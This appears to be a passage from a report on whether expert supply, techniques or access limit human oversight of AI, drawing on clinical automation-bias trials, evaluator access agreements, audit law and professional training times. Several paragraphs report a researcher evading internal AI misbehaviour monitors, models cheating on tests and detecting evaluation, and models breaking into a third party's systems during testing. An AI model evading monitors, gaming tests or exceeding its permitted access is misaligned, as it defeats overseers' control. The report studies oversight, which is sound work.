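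The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, attributes much of the risk to the models themselves. Current oversight works partly because models reason in readable text and have only a limited ability to game tests, but these conditions may not last. If a model no longer wrote out its reasoning, additional reviewers would have no reasoning to read. However, the report covers technical methods, so it doesn't weigh this risk against a shortage of reviewers.

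### How professionals handle wrong answers

Several experiments have measured how often doctors accept an AI system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had made up. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right. If most readers would follow the bad advice on a case, adding more readers to the panel makes a wrong majority more likely.

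A short course on AI does not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the recommendations contained serious errors in three of the six cases. These physicians averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 23 percentage points. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

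The same experts do better or worse depending on how advice is presented to them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. When the advice was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, and about 30% of the time if they saw step-by-step reasoning. Among those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, 63% to 80% of answers matched the wrong diagnosis at the top.

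If those rates held for every case, a large panel would usually settle on the AI's mistake if it saw the ranked list and reject it if it saw the reasoning. Changing the format would then prevent errors that adding radiologists would not. But this comparison rests on very few cases. Judging by GPT-4's accuracy in each format, its first choice was wrong in seven cases with the list, five with the plain diagnosis and four with the reasoning, and these were not all the same cases.

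Citations meant to help people check an AI's answer can mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system that cited medical texts. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 decisions if the cited text did not seem to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if it did. A passage about the right disease or drug can seem to support an answer without settling the question. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference.

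Technique can also help experts resist bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 physicians, much like the one in Pakistan. Some also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light that showed how three other AI models rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

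Most of these experiments contained far more AI errors than a good medical system would make. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) better shows how often harm occurs when the AI is usually right. Pathologists read the same material with and without AI, and the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 93 of those 120, the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. In 12 of those 93, the pathologist had been right without the AI, so the AI misled the pathologist in about 0.2% of all assisted readings.

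In the other 81, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. These errors are more troubling for oversight than those where the AI misled the pathologist, because they suggest that the same material is difficult for both people and AI systems. A second pathologist would help only if they could read that material correctly.

### Judging by reading and judging by doing

Experts can also be wrong as a group because what they are judging does not yet contain the answer. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared research ideas about language models from human researchers and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Expert reviewers who read the ideas scored the AI's higher on average, at 5.4 out of 10 compared with 4.6. Then 43 researchers each spent about 100 hours carrying out one idea without knowing its source, and 58 experts reviewed the results. The average fell to 3.4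 for the AI's ideas and 4.0 for the human ones. That difference was not statistically significant, but the AI's scores had clearly fallen further.

More reviewers reading the original proposals would probably have confirmed the wrong ranking. A different procedure corrected it, which supports the case that techniques are the limit. But that procedure took around 4,400 hours of skilled work for 43 ideas, and a laboratory with unlimited free experts could use it for every idea. Some of what looks like a limit on human judgement is therefore a shortage of expert hours. More hours would not help with every task, however. For example, no number of experts could safely find out whether a model is dangerous by releasing it and waiting.

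### Techniques need experts too

Those who stress the supply of experts can reply that testing a technique requires experts. To compare a ranked list with step-by-step reasoning, Spitzer and colleagues needed radiologists to take part and three more to rate the difficulty of the cases. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* itself proposes to test new methods by a form of sandwiching, in which experts' verdicts show whether non-experts were right. If experts are scarce, such tests will be few and slow, which will slow progress on techniques.

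Some techniques also need experts for as long as they are in use. Ye and Benton needed about a tenth as many expert-graded answers in one setting, and a third as many in the other, to match the results of training directly on an expert's grades. For the cardiologist who needed ten minutes per answer, even a tenth would mean about 1,700 hours of work. When the researchers improved their AI judge by rewriting its instructions, they used most of the expert grades to choose between versions of the judge and to notice when the model being trained had begun to exploit it. An AI model stood in for the expert, so nobody yet knows whether the savings would be as large with people.

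But testing a technique usually takes far less expert time than checking all of a model's output. The 46 physicians in the dermatology experiment needed 20 to 30 minutes each, or about 15 to 23 hours in total. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes each, or 55 hours in total, not counting the three who graded their answers. A field with thousands of specialists can spare that much time, even if recruiting them takes months. The reply is more convincing in a specialty with only a few members, who might have to take part in every trial.

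Researchers can also get reference answers by planting errors, as several of these studies did, or by using research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training ended. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives AI models both a claim and its logical opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and researchers don't need to know which. However, a planted error may be easier to spot than one that has survived training on human approval.

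The supply of experts therefore slows the development of techniques most where only specialists can judge the work. Advice about chest pain is one example, and cardiologists' verdicts are a sound standard for testing any new method of checking it. Researchers can use expert verdicts to show that a method brings other people up to the experts' level, but not that it finds what the experts miss. No profession has a record of correctly judging whether a new model has hidden goals, so there is no expert standard for testing methods that check for them, and training more people for longer would not by itself create one.

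## The case that access, time and money are the limit

Some evaluators say they could already find more problems in frontier models if developers gave them more access, earlier and for longer. If they are right, training more experts or inventing better methods would achieve little until evaluators had enough access, time and money to test the models properly.

### Days instead of weeks

In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), testers said some of them were getting only days to study a model before its release, when they used to get weeks. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped the number of requests, so they reached the limit before they could finish a large test. Bigger tests also cost more because they use more computing power.

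If a developer accepts 1,000 test runs a day and five organisations share them equally, each organisation can do 2,000 runs in ten working days. That gives it an 18% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs. In three days the chance is 6%, and reaching 95% would take 150 days. Hiring another specialist would not change these numbers.

Some evaluators get access for longer than a few days. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 and could read the model's reasoning. It worked without pay and ran only a few tests of its own. Its preliminary assessment relied mainly on earlier research and on what Anthropic told it, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the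 final text.

METR (2026) ran an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to find the limit, so more time alone would not have been enough. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for the previous winter describes the same problem with its best-known measure, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and even an expanded set was nearly too easy to show the models' limits.

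Hard tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 40 flaws would cost $2 million to $4 million. One frontier developer told Canal that its model could instead look for new flaws on the open internet, in software that belongs to other people.

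Part of that price is for expertise, because finding a serious flaw usually takes a skilled security researcher. When these researchers are scarce, an evaluator who has to buy their work may therefore see the problem as a shortage of money.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks to the fact that developers choose whether to let outsiders test unreleased models, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Chan also said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested, problems that more time would not necessarily fix. The complaints about time come from unnamed testers, and Axios does not say how many evaluations developers cut short. Evaluators also have an interest in asking for more access.

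Testing just before release may be too late in any case. That month, during OpenAI's safety testing, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its model. It wants evaluators to have the same access as employees, and was preparing to do this work itself.

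### What METR could see

METR's reviews of Anthropic show what different levels of access allow. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic showed METR five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR researchers, had less access for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The only material they read from Anthropic was the internal version of its August 2026 report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they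 thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but they could not inspect the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it, but did neither.

For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, Anthropic also provided extensive internal data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The two reviews covered different risks, so comparing them doesn't show exactly what the extra data contributed.

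According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic withheld from the public a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR had access to the evidence but lacked a method for interpreting it, which somewhat supports the view that techniques are the limit.

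One earlier project is stronger evidence that access is the limit. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as an AI model trying to evade the software that monitors for severe misbehaviour. The researcher disabled or evaded the monitors with modest effort. A current model would find this much harder because its reasoning is easier to monitor than the researcher's was, and monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. No number of outside experts could have run this test, because they would have had no access to the monitors.

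Anthropic has since made such access routine. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six publish. It can require them to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the agreements fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

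Evaluators who hold companies' secrets also have to protect them. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security.

### Building institutions

Access agreements, secure offices and stable funding all take time to arrange. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* makes a similar point about automated alignment research. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of six to twelve months, once AI systems are capable enough to do it. The paper replies that progress will depend on institutional capacity, which more intelligent AI does not automatically supply. If that is true of automated researchers, it is probably true of human evaluators too, but the paper does not test this.

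There is evidence that AI capability alone can produce some progress in alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI systems to reduce ten known kinds of failure. Public benchmarks or automated tools could measure success on each, and the paper warns that its results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. The argument about institutions is more convincing for hard-to-supervise research, where somebody has to decide what counts as success.

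Governments have begun to set up their own evaluation bodies. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which has more than 100 technical staff and recruits from industry, universities and nonprofits. AISI advertises most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000, plus a pension contribution worth 28.97% of base salary. The Alan Turing Institute, also in London, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a post in offensive security, the study of how to attack computer systems, within a government programme on AI security. Its highest offer was well below AISI's usual minimum. Public bodies can pay very different amounts for related skills, so some of their vacancies may be due to low pay rather than a lack of qualified people.

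The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* was still advertising for researchers and engineers in September 2026. The advert shows that the institute wanted more staff. Figures on applicants, refusals and how long posts stay empty would be needed to show that such staff are hard to find.

### Audits required by law

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, makes some outside checking compulsory. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this.

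LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315*, lists rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results. Such rules should make auditors less dependent on the developer's goodwill than the testers who spoke to Axios, although the developer still chooses the auditor.

The audit is narrower than an evaluation of a model. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor checks the developer's compliance with the Act and assesses the developer's internal controls. Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises that biologists will test every new model for its ability to help make a weapon. An auditor can confirm from records and interviews that the tests took place. Judging whether the tests would have revealed a dangerous model takes someone who understands biology and someone who understands how AI tests go wrong.

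The Act requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, and to be screened for conflicts of interest. An accounting firm may have the independence and auditing skills but lack the technical knowledge, while a specialist nonprofit may have the reverse problem. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reports that CCIA, an industry group representing large technology companies, argued that no credible independent audit ecosystem yet exists. Those companies have reasons to resist new duties, but the objection is plausible because the profession's first compulsory audits are still more than a year away.

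The number of auditors needed may be small. If the Act covered ten developers and each audit took eight people three months, the work would take 240 person-months a year, or 20 full-time jobs. Even if all ten audits ran in the same three months, they would need 80 people, fewer than the AI Security Institute's technical staff. Finding 80 who are also independent of the developers would be harder. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from auditing Anthropic.

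### Who would run short next

Gyges also says that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, even from inside its offices. The same few organisations are in demand elsewhere, since METR and Apollo both have agreements with OpenAI. Teams of six at five developers would need 30 people, and a serious incident at one company could require more at short notice. Better access may therefore create a shortage of evaluators.

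METR's hiring suggests that money could ease a shortage of expert evaluators fairly quickly. METR says it was able to recruit researchers from leading PhD programmes because of strong interest from candidates and support from donors, and it moved some of its contractors into permanent jobs. But METR is one of the best-known employers in the field, and some of its recruits might otherwise have worked for another evaluator.

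People can also enter this field with little experience. The study of automated researchers compared its AI systems with 28 people who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and a paper on the relevant failure. The researchers acknowledge that specialists at frontier developers might have done better. Even so, someone with a strong technical education can gain that much experience far sooner than a medical student can become a cardiologist. AI evaluation specialists are scarce partly because their profession is new and AI developers want to hire the same people.

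Doctors, lawyers and biologists belong to much larger professions, but they take longer to train and most already have other work. They also need less access. A cardiologist can judge the advice about the stress test from the conversation and the ECG alone, while a specialist looking for hidden goals may need records of the model's training.

Some evaluations need both evaluation specialists and scientists. The AI Security Institute (2026) advertised for staff for its Chem Bio team, which studies what AI systems can do in scientific research and how people might misuse them in chemistry and biology. An evaluation specialist can tell whether a model failed because it lacked the right software, and a biologist can tell whether its instructions would work in a laboratory. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference in October 2026 that reviewers need expertise suited to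 the systems they assess. If developers gave such teams earlier access to more models, the teams would need more of both kinds of expert, and the biologists would take longer to train.

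## How long it takes to train an expert in medicine, law, science and security

In medicine, law and science, people typically spend 7 to 12 years after secondary school earning a first professional credential. Most need several more before they can work well without supervision. Preparing a qualified professional to evaluate AI output usually takes only hours or days. A developer that can recruit from an existing profession therefore has a short wait, but one that needs the profession to grow may wait more than a decade.

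### Medicine

American doctors usually spend four years at college and four at medical school. Before they can work alone, they must also complete a residency, a period of supervised work in one specialty. Residency takes three to seven years, according to *The Road to Becoming a Doctor*, a guide from AAMC, the association that represents US medical schools. A family doctor therefore needs at least 11 years, the same total as in ACOFP's *Becoming a Doctor*, a guide to osteopathic medicine. An AAMC leaflet gives a range of 11 to 16 years for doctors in general.

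Training a cardiologist takes about 14 years, including three years of internal medicine after medical school and a three-year fellowship in cardiology. Some cardiologists then specialise in electrophysiology, the treatment of heart rhythm disorders. They can start that training only after completing those six years, according to the *Data Resource Book, Academic Year 2024-2025* (2025) from ACGME, the body that accredits US residencies. A developer looking for someone to judge advice on a rare inherited rhythm disorder would probably want an electrophysiologist.

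In the 2023–24 academic year, 35,042 doctors finished a residency in a pipeline specialty, one that leads to a doctor's primary board certification (ACGME, 2024). Far fewer finish training in any one subspecialty. That year there were 1,129 new cardiologists, 169 new electrophysiologists and 51 new medical toxicologists, who treat poisoning. To supply the 16,700 hours of grading in the earlier example, one year's new cardiologists would each have to work about 15 hours, and one year's new toxicologists about eight weeks full-time. Older colleagues could share the work, but a specialty with few new entrants usually has few older members too.

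The length of medical training does not determine how many people complete it. According to AAMC's *Graduating Medical School Class Statistics*, 55,189 people applied to enter US medical schools in 2022 and 23,810 were accepted. The class of 2026 had 22,189 graduates.

Residency places depend partly on public money. Teaching hospitals spend $26.49 billion a year on residency training. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, covers $6.26 billion of that, and AAMC complains that Medicare's payments have barely changed since 1997. AAMC's members would benefit from higher payments, but its point that more money could pay for more places is hard to dispute.

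Long training slows efforts to increase the number of experts. If medical schools admitted 5,000 extra students in 2027, the first extra family doctors would finish training in 2034 and the first extra cardiologists in 2037.

British students can enter medical school straight from secondary school. Their degree normally takes five years and is followed by a two-year Foundation Programme, with full registration after the programme's first year, according to *Becoming a doctor in the UK* by the General Medical Council, the country's medical regulator. Specialty training takes another three to eight years, according to the Medical Schools Council. Training a British specialist therefore takes 10 to 15 years, close to the American range.

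Britain has added doctors much faster than it has trained them. The GMC's *Data annexe* records 9,237 UK-trained doctors who took up a licence for the first time in 2024, about 30% more than in 2012. Over the same period, the number arriving by other routes, nearly all from abroad, rose from 5,072 to 18,669. AI developers can also recruit across borders, but this does not increase the number of experts in the world.

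Britain could train more specialist doctors if it paid for more training posts. In 2023–24, 30,176 doctors applied for a first post in specialty training and 12,176 received an offer. Radiology had about 12 applications for every post, though this ratio overstates the competition because people can apply for several posts.

### Law

An American lawyer studies for about seven years, four for a bachelor's degree and three for a law degree, and then has to pass a bar exam. A few states, including California and Virginia, let people qualify by studying under a practising lawyer instead of attending law school.

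Most US states do not require new lawyers to complete a period of supervised practice. A newly admitted lawyer can legally advise on a complicated merger, though few clients would want that. The experience required for more serious work is a better guide to how long it takes to develop independent judgement. When a federal court appoints lawyers for a defendant who may face the death penalty, at least one must normally have practised in that court for five years and have three years' experience of felony trials. Federal magistrate judges need five years at the bar. The American Bar Association's standards for certifying specialists call for at least three years of substantial work in the specialty.

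These rules suggest a lawyer is ready for difficult independent work 10 to 12 years after secondary school. This is only an estimate, because legislators and professional bodies set the thresholds without measuring anyone's judgement. England requires two years of legal work before someone can qualify as a solicitor.

Accredited US law schools produce roughly 35,000 to 40,000 graduates a year, equal to about 3% of the country's roughly 1.3 million active lawyers. But legal knowledge is largely specific to a jurisdiction and a field. A New York lawyer may know nothing about Colombian land law, and few American tax lawyers could say whether a chatbot's advice on asylum was sound.

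### Science

The usual credential for a scientist is a research doctorate. The US government surveys everyone who earns one from an American university. For 2024 recipients in science and engineering, the median time since finishing a bachelor's degree was 8.0 years, according to *Median years to science and engineering research doctorate*, from the National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES). Adding four years of college brings the total to about 12 years after secondary school.

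Only part of this time is training. The median recipient had entered the doctoral programme 5.6 years before graduating, and many had worked or taken another degree between the bachelor's degree and the doctorate. The total time from the bachelor's degree varies by field, from 6.7 years in the physical sciences to 7.8 in biology and 11.1 in the health sciences, but the time in the doctoral programme varies much less.

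Many scientists then take a postdoctoral position, a temporary research job under a senior scientist. NCSES's *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities* shows that more than half of new biology doctorates in the United States with definite plans do this. These positions commonly last two to four years, and some people hold several in a row. A biologist may therefore take 14 to 16 years to reach a first independent post. Some of that time is spent waiting for a permanent job, so the total probably overstates how long it takes to learn to judge other people's work. In computer science, where industry hires many people straight from the doctorate, a researcher may be ready after about 12 years.

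American universities awarded 45,929 doctorates in science and engineering in 2024, 65% more than in 2004. The Association of American Medical Colleges reports that only 722 members of the medical school class of 2026 graduated with both an MD and a PhD.

Of the 41,567 new science and engineering doctorates who answered NCSES's question about their plans, 12,445 had no definite job or postdoctoral position. Some will have found one soon afterwards. The share with definite plans had fallen since 2023 in every broad field of science and engineering, and in biology it was 63%. A developer that needs a few hundred more biologists this year could start by recruiting those who are looking for jobs.

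There may be fewer new PhDs in later years. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that major US research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants for autumn 2026 than a year earlier, the second large fall in a row. At the median pace, those students will finish around 2032, so the shortfall would reach the job market then even if admissions recovered next year.

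### Security

Computer security has no single licence. The best-known certification, the CISSP from the professional body ISC2, requires an exam and five years of paid work in at least two of eight areas of security. A relevant degree can replace one of those years. A graduate who goes straight into the field can qualify about eight years after secondary school, and someone who skips college can do it in five. Another well-known certificate, the OSCP, has no experience requirement. Candidates get almost 24 hours to break into a set of computers and another day to write up how they did it.

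Neither certificate closely matches the work of evaluating a frontier model. The CISSP covers a good deal of management and policy. The OSCP is closer to real attacks, but its candidates mostly exploit known weaknesses, while the hardest evaluations involve finding new ones.

Some of the most capable people in security have no credential. Santiago Lopez, an Argentinian who taught himself from online material, had earned more than $1 million by age 19 for reporting software flaws to companies. Such cases are unusual, but they rule out any fixed minimum training time. An employer can learn more about a candidate from the flaws they have found than from their years of study.

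Nobody counts how many people become security experts each year. ISC2's 2024 workforce study estimated that 5.5 million people worked in the field worldwide and that organisations needed another 4.8 million. The second figure is an estimate of need, not a count of vacancies. Respondents named lack of budget as the main cause of short staffing, ahead of a lack of qualified people.

Classified work adds a further wait. In late 2024, a US top-secret clearance took around eight months on average. The delay applies to any profession, so a fully trained biologist without a clearance may have to wait that long to judge a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Agencies can avoid the delay by using people who already have a clearance, but this leaves them fewer experts to choose from.

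### From professional to evaluator

A cardiologist who has never graded a chatbot's answers has to learn what the grades mean. Preparation usually includes a qualifying test, practice grading and discussion of cases where graders disagree.

Suppose the test has 20 answers, each with an agreed verdict, and candidates pass if they match at least 16. A candidate who is right 90% of the time has a 96% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance. With 100 answers and a pass mark of 80, the weaker candidate's chance falls below 2% and the stronger one almost always passes. At ten minutes an answer, the short test takes a little over three hours and the long one about 17. Other experts also have to agree on the verdicts beforehand, which is harder in a field where few people are qualified to judge.

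Graders must also apply the criteria in the same way. Imagine that two doctors each pass 80 answers out of 100 and give the same verdict on 86. If they had each passed 80% at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

The doctors' agreement is only 56% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Most of their 14 disagreements might be about whether "see a doctor soon" counts as urgent advice, which one more sentence in the criteria could settle in minutes. If they come from a real dispute in medicine, more practice probably won't remove them, and the organiser may want to record both opinions.

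Professionals often know little about how AI systems work. The teaching consultants whom Szymanski and colleagues observed had little experience with AI, so they had trouble designing the evaluation criteria that the developers asked for. Some also worried about what would happen to their knowledge once it became training data. A briefing can explain how the systems work and how the experts' knowledge will be used, but an expert who dislikes that use may decide not to take part.

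Specialists may need to study for a task even when it is close to their own work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret results, and recruited 24 specialists for comparison. All had research experience directly related to their task and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was still paid to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before seeing the full problem.

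The specialists then worked on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. They decided which experiments to run, and an AI agent wrote the code. At least two people attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the human baseline. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

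These specialists did the task themselves and a program scored the results, so TasteVal doesn't measure how long it takes to learn to grade AI output. It also had no group of specialists who skipped the reading, so nobody knows how much the reading helped. But the researchers evidently thought half a day to two days of study was worth paying for.

Some of the specialists' skill must have taken longer to learn. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the people who made the strongest human attempts first measured how much a result varied between runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Researchers tend to learn this caution after chance results have misled them a few times.

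A short course may make graders consistent without making them accurate. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training on AI, and their scores still dropped when ChatGPT gave them bad advice. The fourth column below therefore shows the time needed to start work as an evaluator, and some people will need longer to become reliable.

| Field | First credential (years after secondary school) | Independent judgement (years after secondary school) | From professional to evaluator | Number who qualify each year |
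|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicine, US** | 8 | 11–16 (about 14 for a cardiologist) | Hours to days | 35,042 from residencies, 1,129 from cardiology fellowships (2023–24) |
| **Medicine, UK** | 5 | 10–15 | Hours to days | 9,237 UK-trained doctors with a first licence (2024) |
| **Law, US** | 7 | About 10–12 | Hours to days | About 35,000–40,000 law graduates |
| **Science, US** | About 12 | About 12–16 | Hours to days, including 4–16 hours of study in TasteVal | 45,929 science and engineering doctorates (2024) |
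| **Security** | No fixed minimum | About 5–8, by the CISSP's rule | Hours to days, plus months for any clearance | No reliable count |

### Judging without the full credential

The training times in the table are for people who can do a whole job. A cardiologist can examine patients, choose treatments and handle emergencies, but an evaluator may only need to judge one kind of answer. If shorter training is enough for that, the supply of evaluators could grow much faster than the supply of doctors.

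Breast screening in the UK offers a large natural experiment because both radiologists and specially trained radiographers can read mammograms. Two people normally read each one. Radiographers, the staff who take the images, usually have a three-year degree, followed by postgraduate training in breast imaging and then about a year of learning to read mammograms under supervision. That is about five or six years of training, usually with some time at work in between. A radiologist needs about 12 years to complete medical school, the Foundation Programme and five years of radiology training.

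*Performance of Radiologists and Radiographers in Double Reading Mammograms* (Chen, James and colleagues, 2023) compared 224 radiologists with 177 radiographers on about 1.4 million screening examinations. The radiologists found 7.84 cancers per 1,000 examinations and the radiographers 7.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups called back about 5% of women for further tests, so the radiographers did not achieve a similar detection rate by raising more false alarms.

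The true difference might be more than zero. If it were 0.31 per 1,000 examinations, radiographers would find about 310 fewer cancers per million. Double reading may also have made the two groups look more alike, since in some centres the second reader can see the first reader's decision. Even so, these results give little support to the idea that reading a screening mammogram requires a medical degree.

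Reading mammograms suits shorter training unusually well. The question is nearly always the same, and readers in the programme are expected to see thousands of cases a year. They also take regular tests on difficult cases with known answers. Doctors handle whatever falls outside the routine, including further tests and treatment. The radiographers had worked with medical images before they started to read them, so their results do not show what a complete beginner could do in a year.

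Much AI output is less uniform. The chatbot's answer to the man with chest pain involved an ECG, a drug's effects, the timing of a referral and the risks of a stress test. A nurse could probably learn to recognise Wellens' pattern from a few hundred old tracings, and 500 would take about 17 hours at two minutes each. The nurse could then check whether a chatbot had identified the pattern, but might not object if it also recommended a dangerous drug. Evaluators with narrow training are most useful when an expert has already worked out which mistakes to look for.

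### Experience and feedback

The evidence that long practice makes people much better judges is weak, so developers have less reason to wait for the most senior experts. *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) examined 62 evaluations of doctors' knowledge, their adherence to standards of care and their patients' outcomes. Doctors who had been in practice longer did worse on every measure in 32 of the evaluations and better on every measure in only one.

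The older doctors trained under different standards, and some may not have kept up, so the finding doesn't mean that experience itself makes doctors worse. The review also compares qualified doctors with one another, so it isn't evidence that people could skip medical school. It does suggest that a developer shouldn't choose evaluators by seniority alone.

Psychologists' judgements follow a similar pattern. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of more than 4,600 clinicians and found that those with more training or experience were slightly more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average clinician in the more experienced group would be more accurate than about 55% of the less experienced group, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

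Experience seems to help more in some situations than in others. In the older mammogram experiment with invented AI suggestions, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong. This matters for work in which experts have to reject answers that an AI states confidently.

One explanation for these mixed results is that people learn from experience only when they find out whether they were right. Kahneman and Klein (2009) reached this conclusion in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, despite starting from opposite positions. Kahneman was known for research on errors in human judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters and others whose quick decisions were often good. They agreed that intuition deserves trust when a situation has reliable patterns and the person has had a proper chance to learn them. People's confidence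 in their own judgement is a poor guide to whether both conditions hold.

People learn more from a year of practice in professions where they soon find out whether they were right. An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes. Security researchers often find out at once whether an attack works, which may be one reason a teenager can become very good at security research. A radiologist who misses a small tumour may learn of it two years later, or never, and a lawyer who drafts a faulty contract may not hear about it until the parties have a dispute.

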